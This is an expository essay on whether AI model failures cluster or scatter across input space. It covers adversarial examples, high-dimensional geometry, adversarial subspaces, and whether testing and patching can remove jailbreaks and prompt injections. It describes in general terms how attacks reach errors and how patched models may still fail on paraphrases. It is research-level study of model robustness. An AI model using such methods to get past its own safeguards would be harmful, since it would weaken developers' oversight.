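# Are the failures of AI models clustered or scattered across input space?

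## What it means for failures to be clustered

A trained AI model gives wrong or unwanted outputs on some inputs. An image classifier may label a dog as a cat, or a chatbot may give instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have long asked whether the inputs that cause failures form a few coherent groups or are scattered across the enormous range of possible inputs. Testers could find clustered failures one group at a time and developers could repair them, whereas each repair to scattered failures would fix only a small part of the problem. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to make a model safe by repeatedly testing it and fixing the failures they find.

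### The basic terms

A model's *input space* is the set of all inputs it can receive, together with a chosen measure of distance between them. These spaces are so large that nobody can test every input. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit, at the size researchers often use, has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, which allows about $10^{1888}$ images. With 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to choose from, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of a hundred tokens.

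A model's *failure set* is the set of all inputs on which it behaves wrongly according to a stated test. The test has to be stated because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) accounts for this by counting an attack as blocked when the probability of the harmful outcome falls below a chosen threshold. The failure set therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model.

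A classifier divides its input space into regions, one or more for each answer it can give. The *decision boundary* is the surface where the answer changes. A classifier makes mistakes wherever its boundary differs from the correct one.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered stop signs that vision systems classified as speed limit signs. The alteration can be too faint to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image classifier's label for a photograph by shifting the photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

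A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a language model give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user asks for something dangerous and the model refuses, but it complies when the user rephrases the request as a hypothetical or claims to have some official role. The change to the prompt is easy to see, and the new prompt may share almost no wording with the original.

A *patch* is a change a developer makes to a model or its filters in response to a failure someone found. OpenAI patched the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser after the company's automated testing found a new class of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material the agent will process. OpenAI retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

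### Why the failure rate does not settle the question

Suppose a program accepts two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, each from 1 to 10,000. It has 100 million possible inputs and gives the wrong output on exactly 100 of them, or one in a million.

Those 100 inputs could be a single block, with $x$ and $y$ both between 1 and 10. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of such a fault, in which a programmer forgot to double a number for inputs in one small square. Or they could be 100 isolated points, each wrong for a separate reason, like 100 typos in a giant lookup table.

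Random testing needs a million tries on average to hit the first failure in either program, and the two look equally reliable until then. With the block, a tester who finds one failing pair can try its neighbours, see the whole square and correct one line. With the specks, the neighbours all pass, and correcting the one bad entry leaves 99. When $k$ bad entries remain, the next one takes $100{,}000{,}000/k$ random tests on average, and summing that from $k = 100$ down to $k = 1$ gives about 519 million tests and 100 separate corrections, against one million tests and one correction for the block. (Majumdar and Chavan do the same sum for attacks on AI systems.)

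Software testers have known for decades that it matters whether failures cluster. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) distinguishes a region's failure rate, which describes its size, from its failure pattern, which describes its shape and orientation. The patterns are commonly called block, strip and point. A strip typically comes from a misplaced condition, such as "less than 0" where the programmer needed "less than 1", and it resembles the errors a classifier makes when its boundary is slightly misplaced. Chen and colleagues review several studies of ordinary programs in which the failures mostly formed contiguous regions. Testers therefore spread their tests out, since an input close to one that passed will probably pass too. In some studies, this halved the number of tests needed to reach a first failure.

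The 100 failures can also be far apart and still share one cause. Suppose the program fails whenever $x$ and $y$ are both multiples of 1,000. This again gives 100 failing pairs, each 1,000 steps from the next, so they look like isolated specks on the grid. Yet they all come from one faulty line, and one correction removes them all. Chen and colleagues' example of a point pattern works this way, with multiples of 4. If the tester instead plots each input by its remainders after division by 1,000, all 100 failures land on the same spot.

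Nobody wrote a trained model's rules line by line, so a developer can't fix a failure by correcting a faulty line. The developer instead retrains the model or puts a filter in front of it, and then has to find out how many other failures that removed.

### Close together by what measure

As in the example with remainders, a model's failures can look clustered in one space and scattered in another, and researchers have many spaces to choose from.

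The simplest spaces use the raw input, meaning pixels for images and tokens for text. Distances in these spaces match human judgements of similarity poorly. Two photographs of the same dog from opposite sides differ in nearly every pixel. For text, *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a collection of sentence pairs, uses the example of "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A measure that counts words puts these two at distance zero, although the trips go in opposite directions. "Which planes leave JFK for Miami?" shares no words with the first phrase but asks for nearly the same thing. If a model fails on both of these requests, the failures are far apart as text but close in meaning.

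A *sentence embedding* is meant to capture the second kind of closeness. It is a list of numbers that a model computes for a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for diagnosing language models, computes its embeddings from the question, the tested model's answer and the verdict on that answer, and then looks for dense groups. This is sensible for finding inputs that fail in the same way. But two failures can then land close together partly because they are similar failures, so the groups are weak evidence that the questions themselves are close together.

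Some researchers choose the axes by hand. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, score each prompt on how indirectly it makes a request and how much authority its writer claims, then plot the failures on a square grid with these two traits as its axes. They find broad failing regions in some models. They say their smoothness claims apply to this grid and to a sentence embedding, not to token edits. Prompts also differ in many other traits, so two prompts in the same cell may have little else in common.

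A third option is the model's *representation* of an input, the vector of internal activations that encodes it. *FailPatch* (2026) compares three spaces in models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements: the visual features, the hidden activations that lead to an action, and the predicted actions. A linear classifier separated stretches of activity associated with failure from normal ones best in the hidden activations. Its accuracy there, averaged over the two classes, was 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and it stayed near chance when the labels were shuffled. The activations therefore do contain information about failure, but the classifier still mislabeled about a quarter of the stretches.

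Finally, people can sort failures by description. A describable group of inputs on which a model fails consistently is a *failure mode*. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that people confuse when they talk loosely about "error types": the individual failures, the labels researchers put on them, the hidden modes those labels are meant to track, and the fixes. The labels depend on how finely researchers choose to divide the failures, so a few labels covering most failures doesn't necessarily mean that the failures are strongly clustered. In one set of coding tests the paper cites, two labels cover 86% of all failures, but one of them is the error that Python raises when a check fails. In tests of this kind, that error mostly means the program ran and gave a wrong answer, which can happen because of many unrelated mistakes.

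### Six properties that "clustered" can mean

"Clustered" can refer to any of six properties of a model's failures. Failures can have one of these properties without the others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

*Small size* means that the failure set takes up a small share of the input space. That share depends on how the inputs are weighted. For example, the program that fails on multiples of 1,000 is reliable if its users type numbers at random, but much less reliable if they often type round numbers.

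*Nearness to ordinary inputs* means that a small change to a typical input can produce a failure. Even a very small set of failures can have this property. One possible explanation of adversarial examples, proposed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), is that they are extremely improbable yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as fractions lie close to every number on the number line. If so, random testing would almost never find a failure, but an attacker could reach one by slightly changing almost any image.

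*Contiguity* means that one can move from one failing input to another in small steps without leaving the failure set. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) contrasts large contiguous regions with failures "scattered randomly in small pockets", and its measurements around individual images support the idea of large contiguous regions. They don't show whether the region around one image connects to the region around the next.

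Failures have a *shared direction* when the same change produces errors from many different starting points. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, which it did with 1.6% error. They then added one fixed pattern of pixel changes to every image of one digit and subtracted it from every image of the other, and the error rose to 99%. These failures share a direction even though the altered images differ from one another as much as the originals did.

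*Sharing across models*, which researchers call *transfer*, means that an input that breaks one model also breaks others. Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as common among image classifiers, even those with different designs and different training data. Transfer doesn't tell us how any one model's failures are arranged in input space. For example, if two programs use the same lookup table with 100 isolated typos, all 100 failures transfer even though they are scattered.

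*Shared repair* means that one patch removes many failures together. The failures a patch removes are its *patch region*. Shared repair is the property that matters most to a developer, and it is the hardest to read off a map because it depends on the model and the repair as well as the inputs. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognise paraphrases using pairs of questions from the website Quora. It scored over 90% on such pairs but only 33% on their own pairs, which, like the flight sentences, reuse the same words in a different order. Adding 12,000 of the new pairs to its training raised that score to 85% without hurting its performance on the old ones. A simpler model that only counts words learned nothing useful from the same additions, because word counts carry no information about order. A human reader would see one group of failures in both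 cases, but the same patch removed most of that group in BERT and hardly any of it in the word counter.

### The argument for mapping and patching

The hope that overseers can map a model's failures and repair them rests on an argument with four premises.

1. The model's failures fall into few coherent groups.
2. Testing can find those groups.
3. One patch clears a whole group.
4. Patches hold over time and do not cause new failures.

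If all four are true, a finite amount of work removes the failures, or at least those that matter for the use at hand.

The first premise may be true of one system and false of another. Arbuzov and colleagues defend it for bounded deployments, such as a tool that reviews contracts under fixed rules with a fixed set of documents, where they expect a small set of recurring failures. For a model that has to handle any task, they argue that new kinds of failure can keep appearing and that no finite set of fixes covers them all.

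The second and fourth premises correspond closely to conditions in Majumdar and Chavan's formal model, which guarantees that repairs will eventually cover every attack in a finite set. Testing must keep some real chance of reaching every attack that still works, and using varied tests does not prove that it does. Developers must block each reported attack, and the protection must last, although further training can weaken earlier safeguards. The third premise is stronger than the guarantee requires, since the guarantee holds even if each repair covers only the attack that prompted it. But blocking one prompt may leave its paraphrases working, and a repair that blocks a whole family of attacks can save a great deal of testing. The fourth premise also covers side effects, such as a filter that stops a jailbreak but starts blocking harmless questions.

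Each premise can be false on its own, and the consequences differ. If there are few groups of failures but testing misses some, developers will be confident in an incomplete list. If testing finds the groups but no patch fixes them, operators still know where not to use the model. If patches fix the groups but later stop working, developers have to make the same repairs again.

A weaker version of the argument is that patching never removes every failure but limits the harm for as long as the developer keeps working. OpenAI has stated a position like this on its browser agent. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and as hoping to stay ahead of attackers through automated testing and rapid response. This version doesn't require finding every failure, but it works only if testers find the failures that matter, and developers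 patch them, before attackers can exploit them.

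## How a tiny failure set can lie close to almost every input

The comparison between adversarial examples and fractions came from a puzzling result with handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel made a small network misclassify every digit. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly. To explain this, the paper proposed that the errors sit in improbable "pockets" that form a dense set.

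A set is dense if every point has a member of the set within any distance, however small. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns the analogy into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every fraction wrong. A number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being a fraction, so this classifier passes every random test even though its errors are dense. The paper then raises the question of why a neural network would learn such a strange rule.

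An ordinary network's failures can't be dense in the strict sense, which would put an error arbitrarily close to every image. The network computes its scores with continuous functions, so if the correct label wins by any margin at one image, it also wins at every image close enough to that one, leaving a small error-free ball around it. The 2013 experiments could only show that an error lay within a short distance of each image tested. That weaker result doesn't determine the shape of the failure set, and high-dimensional geometry can explain it without pockets of errors.

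### Concentration of measure

A random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions has $n$ coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. On an ordinary globe that is 0.58, and random points land at all latitudes. In 500 dimensions it is 0.045, so nearly all of the sphere's surface lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction you call north.

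Suppose a model errs on 1% of the surface, and these errors form a cap around the north pole. On a globe, the cap ends at height 0.98, far from the equator. In 500 dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point is nearly normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{500}$, and a normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time. A cap covering 1% of the surface therefore extends down to height $2.33/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.10. A typical point lies near the equator, so it is only about 0.10 from an error.

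The cap is the best case because, by an isoperimetric inequality (a result relating the size of a set to the extent of its boundary), no other set covering 1% of the sphere is farther on average from the rest. Errors that form another shape, or lie in many pieces, are on average at least as close. Mathematicians call this effect *concentration of measure*. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe a concentrated space as one in which any subset with a noticeable share of the probability, such as 1%, is a small distance from almost all points, such as 99%. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), the share of points farther than $\varepsilon$ from such a set falls roughly like $e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$.

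### The two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task in which this geometry holds exactly, described in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). The inputs are points in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

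They then took random points on the inner sphere and moved each one along the sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's error. Each moved point was still a valid input with the same correct answer. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. This also counts against the idea that adversarial examples must lie where real data is improbable, because every point on the sphere is equally probable. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) traces the history of that idea.

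Their theorem puts a ceiling on the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error. If the model errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the ceiling is approximately

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. An error rate of 1% gives the 0.10 worked out above, and one in ten million gives 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances came close to the ceiling.

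The formula shows that fixing only some of the errors increases the distance to the nearest one very little in this setting. If a developer cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, that distance grows by only a third, from 2.33 to 3.09 in units of $1/\sqrt{n}$, even in the best arrangement of errors. Doubling the original distance would require cutting the 1% error rate about 6,000-fold.

The theorem places no limit on a model with no errors, and such models exist for this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the spheres, and Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network of squared units that solved the task perfectly with unlimited data. With only a million training points, the same network learned an ellipsoid that was too long or too short along most of its 500 axes, although its estimated error rate was at most about $10^{-11}$.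 Its errors on the inner sphere are the parts of the sphere that stick out of the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is too short along two or more axes, those parts form one connected region that reaches widely separated places on the sphere.

### The half-space calculation

Random noise added to a photograph lies close to a sphere, even though photographs themselves do not. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to work out how close errors should be to an ordinary image. The calculation starts with a correctly classified image and adds Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. In $n$ dimensions the noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The calculation also assumes that the failure set near this image is a *half-space*, meaning everything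 on the far side of a flat boundary.

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the model errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, the boundary must therefore be at distance

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is $2.33\sigma$ away in any number of dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so typical noise has length $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\sigma$. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

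This would explain the puzzle about the digits. If we shrink the noise until its total length equals the distance to the nearest error, the boundary is 388 standard deviations away, so random noise will never cross it in practice. An attacker who takes a step of the same length straight towards the boundary crosses it every time. This happens even though the failure set has a very simple shape.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each image, they compared the noise level that caused 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most images fell near the predicted line, which fits Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly. For one photograph of a panda, the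 formula predicted that the nearest input labeled "miniature poodle" would be at distance 0.246 and an attack found one at 0.189, while typical noise had a length of about 31. But an attack that could pick any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so a single plane does not describe all the errors near an image.

They also drew flat slices through image space that contained an image, an error found with noise and an error found by attack. In the slices they highlight, both errors lay in the same connected region, and the error found by attack differed only in being closer to the original image.

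### Why nearness is no evidence of scatter

If the failure set is a half-space, attacking 10,000 images produces 10,000 adversarial examples that all lie just beyond one flat boundary, and moving that boundary back would correct them all. They still look scattered in pixel space because they are about as far apart as the original images. So we can't use the fact that almost every input has an error nearby to judge whether errors are scattered.

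If anything, the measured distances are evidence for the opposite. Two models could each err on 1% of noisy copies, one with a single flat boundary and the other with 100 flat boundaries facing in unrelated directions, each cutting off 0.01% of the copies. From a typical noisy copy, the nearest error is $2.33\sigma$ away in the first model but only about $1.26\sigma$ away in the second, because the noise has usually already moved the input most of the way towards one of the 100 boundaries.

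For noisy copies of an image, the median distance to the nearest error is provably at most the half-space value, whatever the shape of the failure set. Ford and colleagues measured five models and found distances close to that maximum, which favours a large region of errors near each image over many small ones. Attacks can miss the nearest error and so overstate the distance, so I would not rely heavily on this result without the similar one on the spheres. The measurements, like those of Tramèr and colleagues, also concern only one image at a time.

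### Whether real images concentrate

The sphere theorem depends on data being spread evenly over many dimensions. According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), explanations that derive adversarial examples from ordinary test error all need the inputs of each class to be concentrated in this way. Gilmer and colleagues had already questioned whether real data meets this condition. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they constructed a half-space that contained 1% of the images and was at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. A network they trained had an error rate of only 0.7%, but the nearest error to an image was on average just 1.3 away. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and a plane that cuts across a direction of high variation can be far from most images.

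Mahloujifar and colleagues turned this into a general test by searching for a failure set that holds a fixed share of the images while leaving as few other images as possible within an attacker's reach. On CIFAR-10, with an attacker able to change each pixel value by up to 8/255, they found a set that held 14% of the images and grew to 29% when they added everything within reach. A real model trained to resist attacks had an error rate of 13%, which grew to 53% when they included the images an attacker could turn into errors.

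Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces and found a set that grew much less, from 5.2% of the images to 6.3%. Concentration therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that withstands these attacks on about 94% of CIFAR-10 images, though nobody has shown that training can find one. This objection doesn't apply to the half-space calculation for Gaussian noise, because that calculation relies only on noise around a single image, which is Gaussian by construction.

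Training also changes how near the errors are. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, attacked networks that classify photographs of food. They tested a standard network, ResNet-50, on 64-by-64-pixel images with and without adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images. Fooling it on 90% of images took 23 times as much mean squared change per pixel with adversarial training as without it. Both versions had the same input space, so the number of dimensions alone cannot determine the distance to the nearest error.

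In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class lies almost entirely in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robust classifier does exist if every class occupies a small region of its own and these regions are far enough apart.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes. The classes took up tiny volumes, which shrank further as resolution rose. With these estimates, a well-known theorem on the inevitability of adversarial examples gives only a negative lower bound on their probability, so it guarantees nothing. The estimates rest on artificially varied copies of a limited set of pictures, which may understate how much each class varies. But at the attack sizes the paper treats as typical,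 the estimated rate of shrinkage would have to be about 2,000 times too high for the theorem to guarantee anything.

Even so, attacks became easier as images grew. As images went from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust models on 90% of images fell by a factor of between about 6 and more than 20. The half-space formula predicts a larger fall, by a factor of 39 (the growth in the number of pixels), if the error rate under a given strength of pixel noise stays the same. The total length of the change grew, since there were more pixels to add up, so whether errors got nearer depends on the measure of distance.

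Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) gives some reason to look at the networks, because it proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples before any training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

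### Why the geometry fits text poorly

The half-space calculation assumes that an input can move by an arbitrarily small amount in any direction, but the smallest possible edit to a prompt adds, removes or swaps a whole token. A single swap can change which answer is right. A language model converts each token into a vector in a continuous space, but a user who types a prompt can only reach the vectors that correspond to actual tokens.

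Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two inputs differ, suits text better. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that errors only a few changes away are a natural result of dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions. But its inputs are lists of real numbers, so a changed entry can take any value, whereas a changed token must come from a fixed vocabulary.

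Concentration does occur under Hamming distance, but in a weaker form. If the 100 tokens of a prompt were independent random draws, McDiarmid's inequality would imply that the average distance from a prompt to any failure set with 1% of the probability is at most $\sqrt{100 \ln(100)/2}$, or about 15, token changes. Changing 15 of a prompt's 100 tokens often turns it into a different request. Tokens in real text also depend heavily on one another, so even this bound does not carry over directly.

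*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on robustness that holds for any measure of distance between inputs. The limit is low when two independently drawn inputs are often close together but produce different outputs. Two independently drawn prompts of any length rarely differ by only a few tokens, so when distance is counted in token edits, the limit stays near 100% and rules out almost nothing. A distance based on meaning would produce more close pairs and could give a tighter limit, but that limit would depend on which sentence embedding the researchers chose.

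## How many directions lead to failure from one input

The distances to the nearest error suggest that each image lies near a broad region of errors rather than scattered tiny pockets. Another test is to count the independent directions that lead from an image to an error. This count also matters for repair, because fixing the errors in one direction helps little if dozens of other directions still lead to errors.

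### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues began their argument against the pockets picture with a linear classifier, a very simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the total is above a threshold. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01. If the attacker raises the pixels with positive weights by 0.01 and lowers the others by the same amount, every change increases the total, which rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.78. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only 0.03.

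Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks also behave almost linearly, so the *gradient* can take the place of the weights. The gradient lists how fast the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) rises as each pixel's value rises. They shifted every pixel of handwritten digits by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the digits. Training on digits with random shifts of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, while training on digits shifted using the gradient reduced it to 17.9%.

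In a linear model, any step that goes even partly along the gradient causes an error if it is long enough, and a longer step in the same direction never corrects it. To see whether a network behaves this way, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along its attack direction and plotted the network's score for each digit. The scores were nearly piecewise linear, and the answers stayed wrong over a wide range of step sizes. If the errors lay in small pockets, the answer should have switched repeatedly between right and wrong. The plot is good evidence against such pockets along that line, but it covers only one line through one image.

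Two 2025 papers, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, apply similar arithmetic to a network's internal features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features partly overlap, which is called *superposition*. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and the network can learn to suppress small amounts of this interference. An attacker can activate many features that each overlap a little with a target feature, until the combined interference is too large to suppress.

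### Counting the directions

As in the half-space calculation, a random step in 784 dimensions typically has to be about 28 times as long as the shortest one to cross a flat boundary. So a count of the directions that lead to failure is meaningful only for a fixed budget, the maximum length of a step. Tramèr and colleagues calculated how many mutually perpendicular steps within a budget can each cause an error. The space these steps span is called an *adversarial subspace*.

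Let $g$ be the gradient in a space of $d$ dimensions, and let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be orthogonal vectors of length 1. Their lemma states that if each inner product $g \cdot u_i$ is at least $\alpha\|g\|$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then the largest possible $k$ is $\min(\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor, d)$. The proof takes two steps:

1. The squared components of $g$ along orthogonal directions cannot add up to more than its squared length, so $k\alpha^2\|g\|^2 \le \sum_i (g \cdot u_i)^2 \le \|g\|^2$, which gives $k \le 1/\alpha^2$. Also, $k$ cannot exceed $d$.
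2. To reach this limit, choose the vectors so that $g$ points along their sum. Each inner product is then $\|g\|/\sqrt{k}$, which is at least $\alpha\|g\|$.

With $\alpha = 0.2$ there is room for 25 directions. Each is about 78 degrees away from the gradient.

The value of $\alpha$ depends on the attack. A step of length $\varepsilon$ along $u_i$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\, g \cdot u_i$. If an error requires the loss to rise by $\gamma$, then $g \cdot u_i$ must be at least $\gamma/\varepsilon$, so

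$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\|g\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma^2} \right\rfloor, d\right).$$

(Tramèr and colleagues print the fraction for $\alpha$ upside down, which would make the number of directions fall as the budget grows.)

In this approximation, the shortest distance to an error is $\gamma/\|g\|$. The number of directions is the square of the ratio of the attacker's budget to that distance, up to a maximum of $d$. A budget five times the shortest distance gives 25 directions, and a budget ten times that distance gives 100. The count depends as much on the budget as on the model. A single flat boundary produces all 25 directions, so the count is not the number of separate faults.

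Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify MNIST digits. They used the gradient of one network, the source, to choose directions and kept those that fooled it. They then checked which of these also fooled a second network, the target. They tested fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, and convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image.

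| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of directions that fooled the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Average number that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random steps in the spanned space that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random steps in the spanned space that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable digits, the fully connected source model had more than 200 directions that led to failure. The results of the random steps suggest that these directions lead into one region, because if they led into separate pockets, steps that landed between the pockets would often not cause a failure.

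But that result is probably weaker than it looks. Half of all steps in the spanned space go against the gradient, and if the boundary is flat, those steps make the right answer more certain. A success rate of 99% therefore suggests that the random steps mixed the directions with positive weights. Such a mixture is much more closely aligned with the gradient than any of the separate directions, so it is an easier attack. This would also explain why 63% of the random steps fooled the convolutional target when only about two in fifteen of the separate directions did.

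The steps could also be large, up to 5 units long, while a typical MNIST image has a length of only about 9.2. With steps limited to half that length, the formula gives about 11 directions for the fully connected network instead of 44. A different search, which stayed inside the exactly linear piece of the network around each image, found 2.58 directions on average. Most of the 44 directions therefore seem to depend on the network staying roughly linear beyond that piece.

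Tramèr and colleagues also tested a malware detector whose inputs are 1,000 yes-or-no features. Like tokens, these features can't be changed by a small amount. They found an average of 42 separate groups of at most ten features, and flipping all the features in any one group fooled the detector. Flipping ten random features did not increase its errors. The researchers did not check whether the altered programs would still work.

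### Attacks confined to part of the input

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) drew a new random subspace for each image and let the attack change the image only within it. They tested classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attack's success rate dropped sharply only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the input's dimensions.

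The success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity,

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q},$$

where $V$ is the subspace, $X$ is the whole input space and $q$ depends on how the attack measures size. For ordinary length, $q = 2$. An attacker limited to 10% of the dimensions then does as well as an unrestricted one by taking steps about 3.2 times as long. If the budget instead limits the change to each pixel, $q = 1$ and the attacker needs changes ten times as large.

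A linear model predicts this rule. A random subspace with a tenth of the dimensions contains, on average, a tenth of the gradient's squared length, so the part of the gradient the attacker can use is about $1/\sqrt{10}$ as long. Godfrey and colleagues take the close fit as support for the linear explanation. They tested only image classifiers and random subspaces. An attacker who chooses the subspace can do better.

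The same rule shows why the choice of directions matters more than their number. A random 25-dimensional subspace of the 784-pixel space has 3.2% of the dimensions, so an attacker confined to it needs steps about 5.6 times as long. A 25-dimensional subspace built by the method of Tramèr and colleagues contains the whole gradient, so an attacker confined to it doesn't need longer steps in a linear model.

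### Blocking some of the directions

A 25-dimensional region helps a developer in one way, because it is coherent and takes up few of the 784 available dimensions. But if the developer makes a linear model ignore all movement along five of the 25 directions, an attacker can still use the other 20. Four-fifths of the gradient's squared length also remains, so the attacker's best step only has to be 12% longer than before.

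The developer could do far better by blocking the single direction of the gradient. Every remaining step would then be at right angles to the gradient and leave the loss unchanged, so all 25 routes would close. There can therefore be many more directions that lead to failure than a developer has to block.

In a real network this is harder, because the gradient changes from image to image and also along the way to an error. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next. Images and their adversarial versions lay on different pieces, and the network changed pieces more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity, but contiguous errors only require the network to be nearly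 linear, which it can be even with many small bends. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of work on the shape of decision boundaries, describes them as flat in some directions and highly curved in others.

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) used the weights and activations of a convolutional network for MNIST digits to calculate, for each image, seven directions to which the network should be especially sensitive. They then attacked the network with changes up to a tenth of the image's length, which succeeded on 28.01% of the images. Removing the part of each change that lay along the seven directions cut the success rate to 9.20%, while removing the part along seven random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

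Seven of 784 directions accounted for about two-thirds of the successful attacks. This probably overstates how much blocking those seven would protect the network, since the attacker did not get to search again in the remaining 777 dimensions. The budget was also less than a fifth of that used by Tramèr and colleagues. By their formula, the smaller budget leaves about a thirtieth as many directions to block. Johnson and Rim also trained a new network with a penalty based on the same calculation. Fresh attacks with the same budget succeeded on 11.06% of images, compared with 5.77% for a network trained with a standard form of adversarial training that takes more computation.

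Their results cover only MNIST, but *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports across several datasets and network designs that adversarial changes have a low-rank structure, meaning that relatively few directions account for much of them. However, blocking those directions can remove information the network needs. According to *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), the subspaces that contain most of an adversarial change are also the most useful for classifying images correctly.

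### Local intrinsic dimensionality

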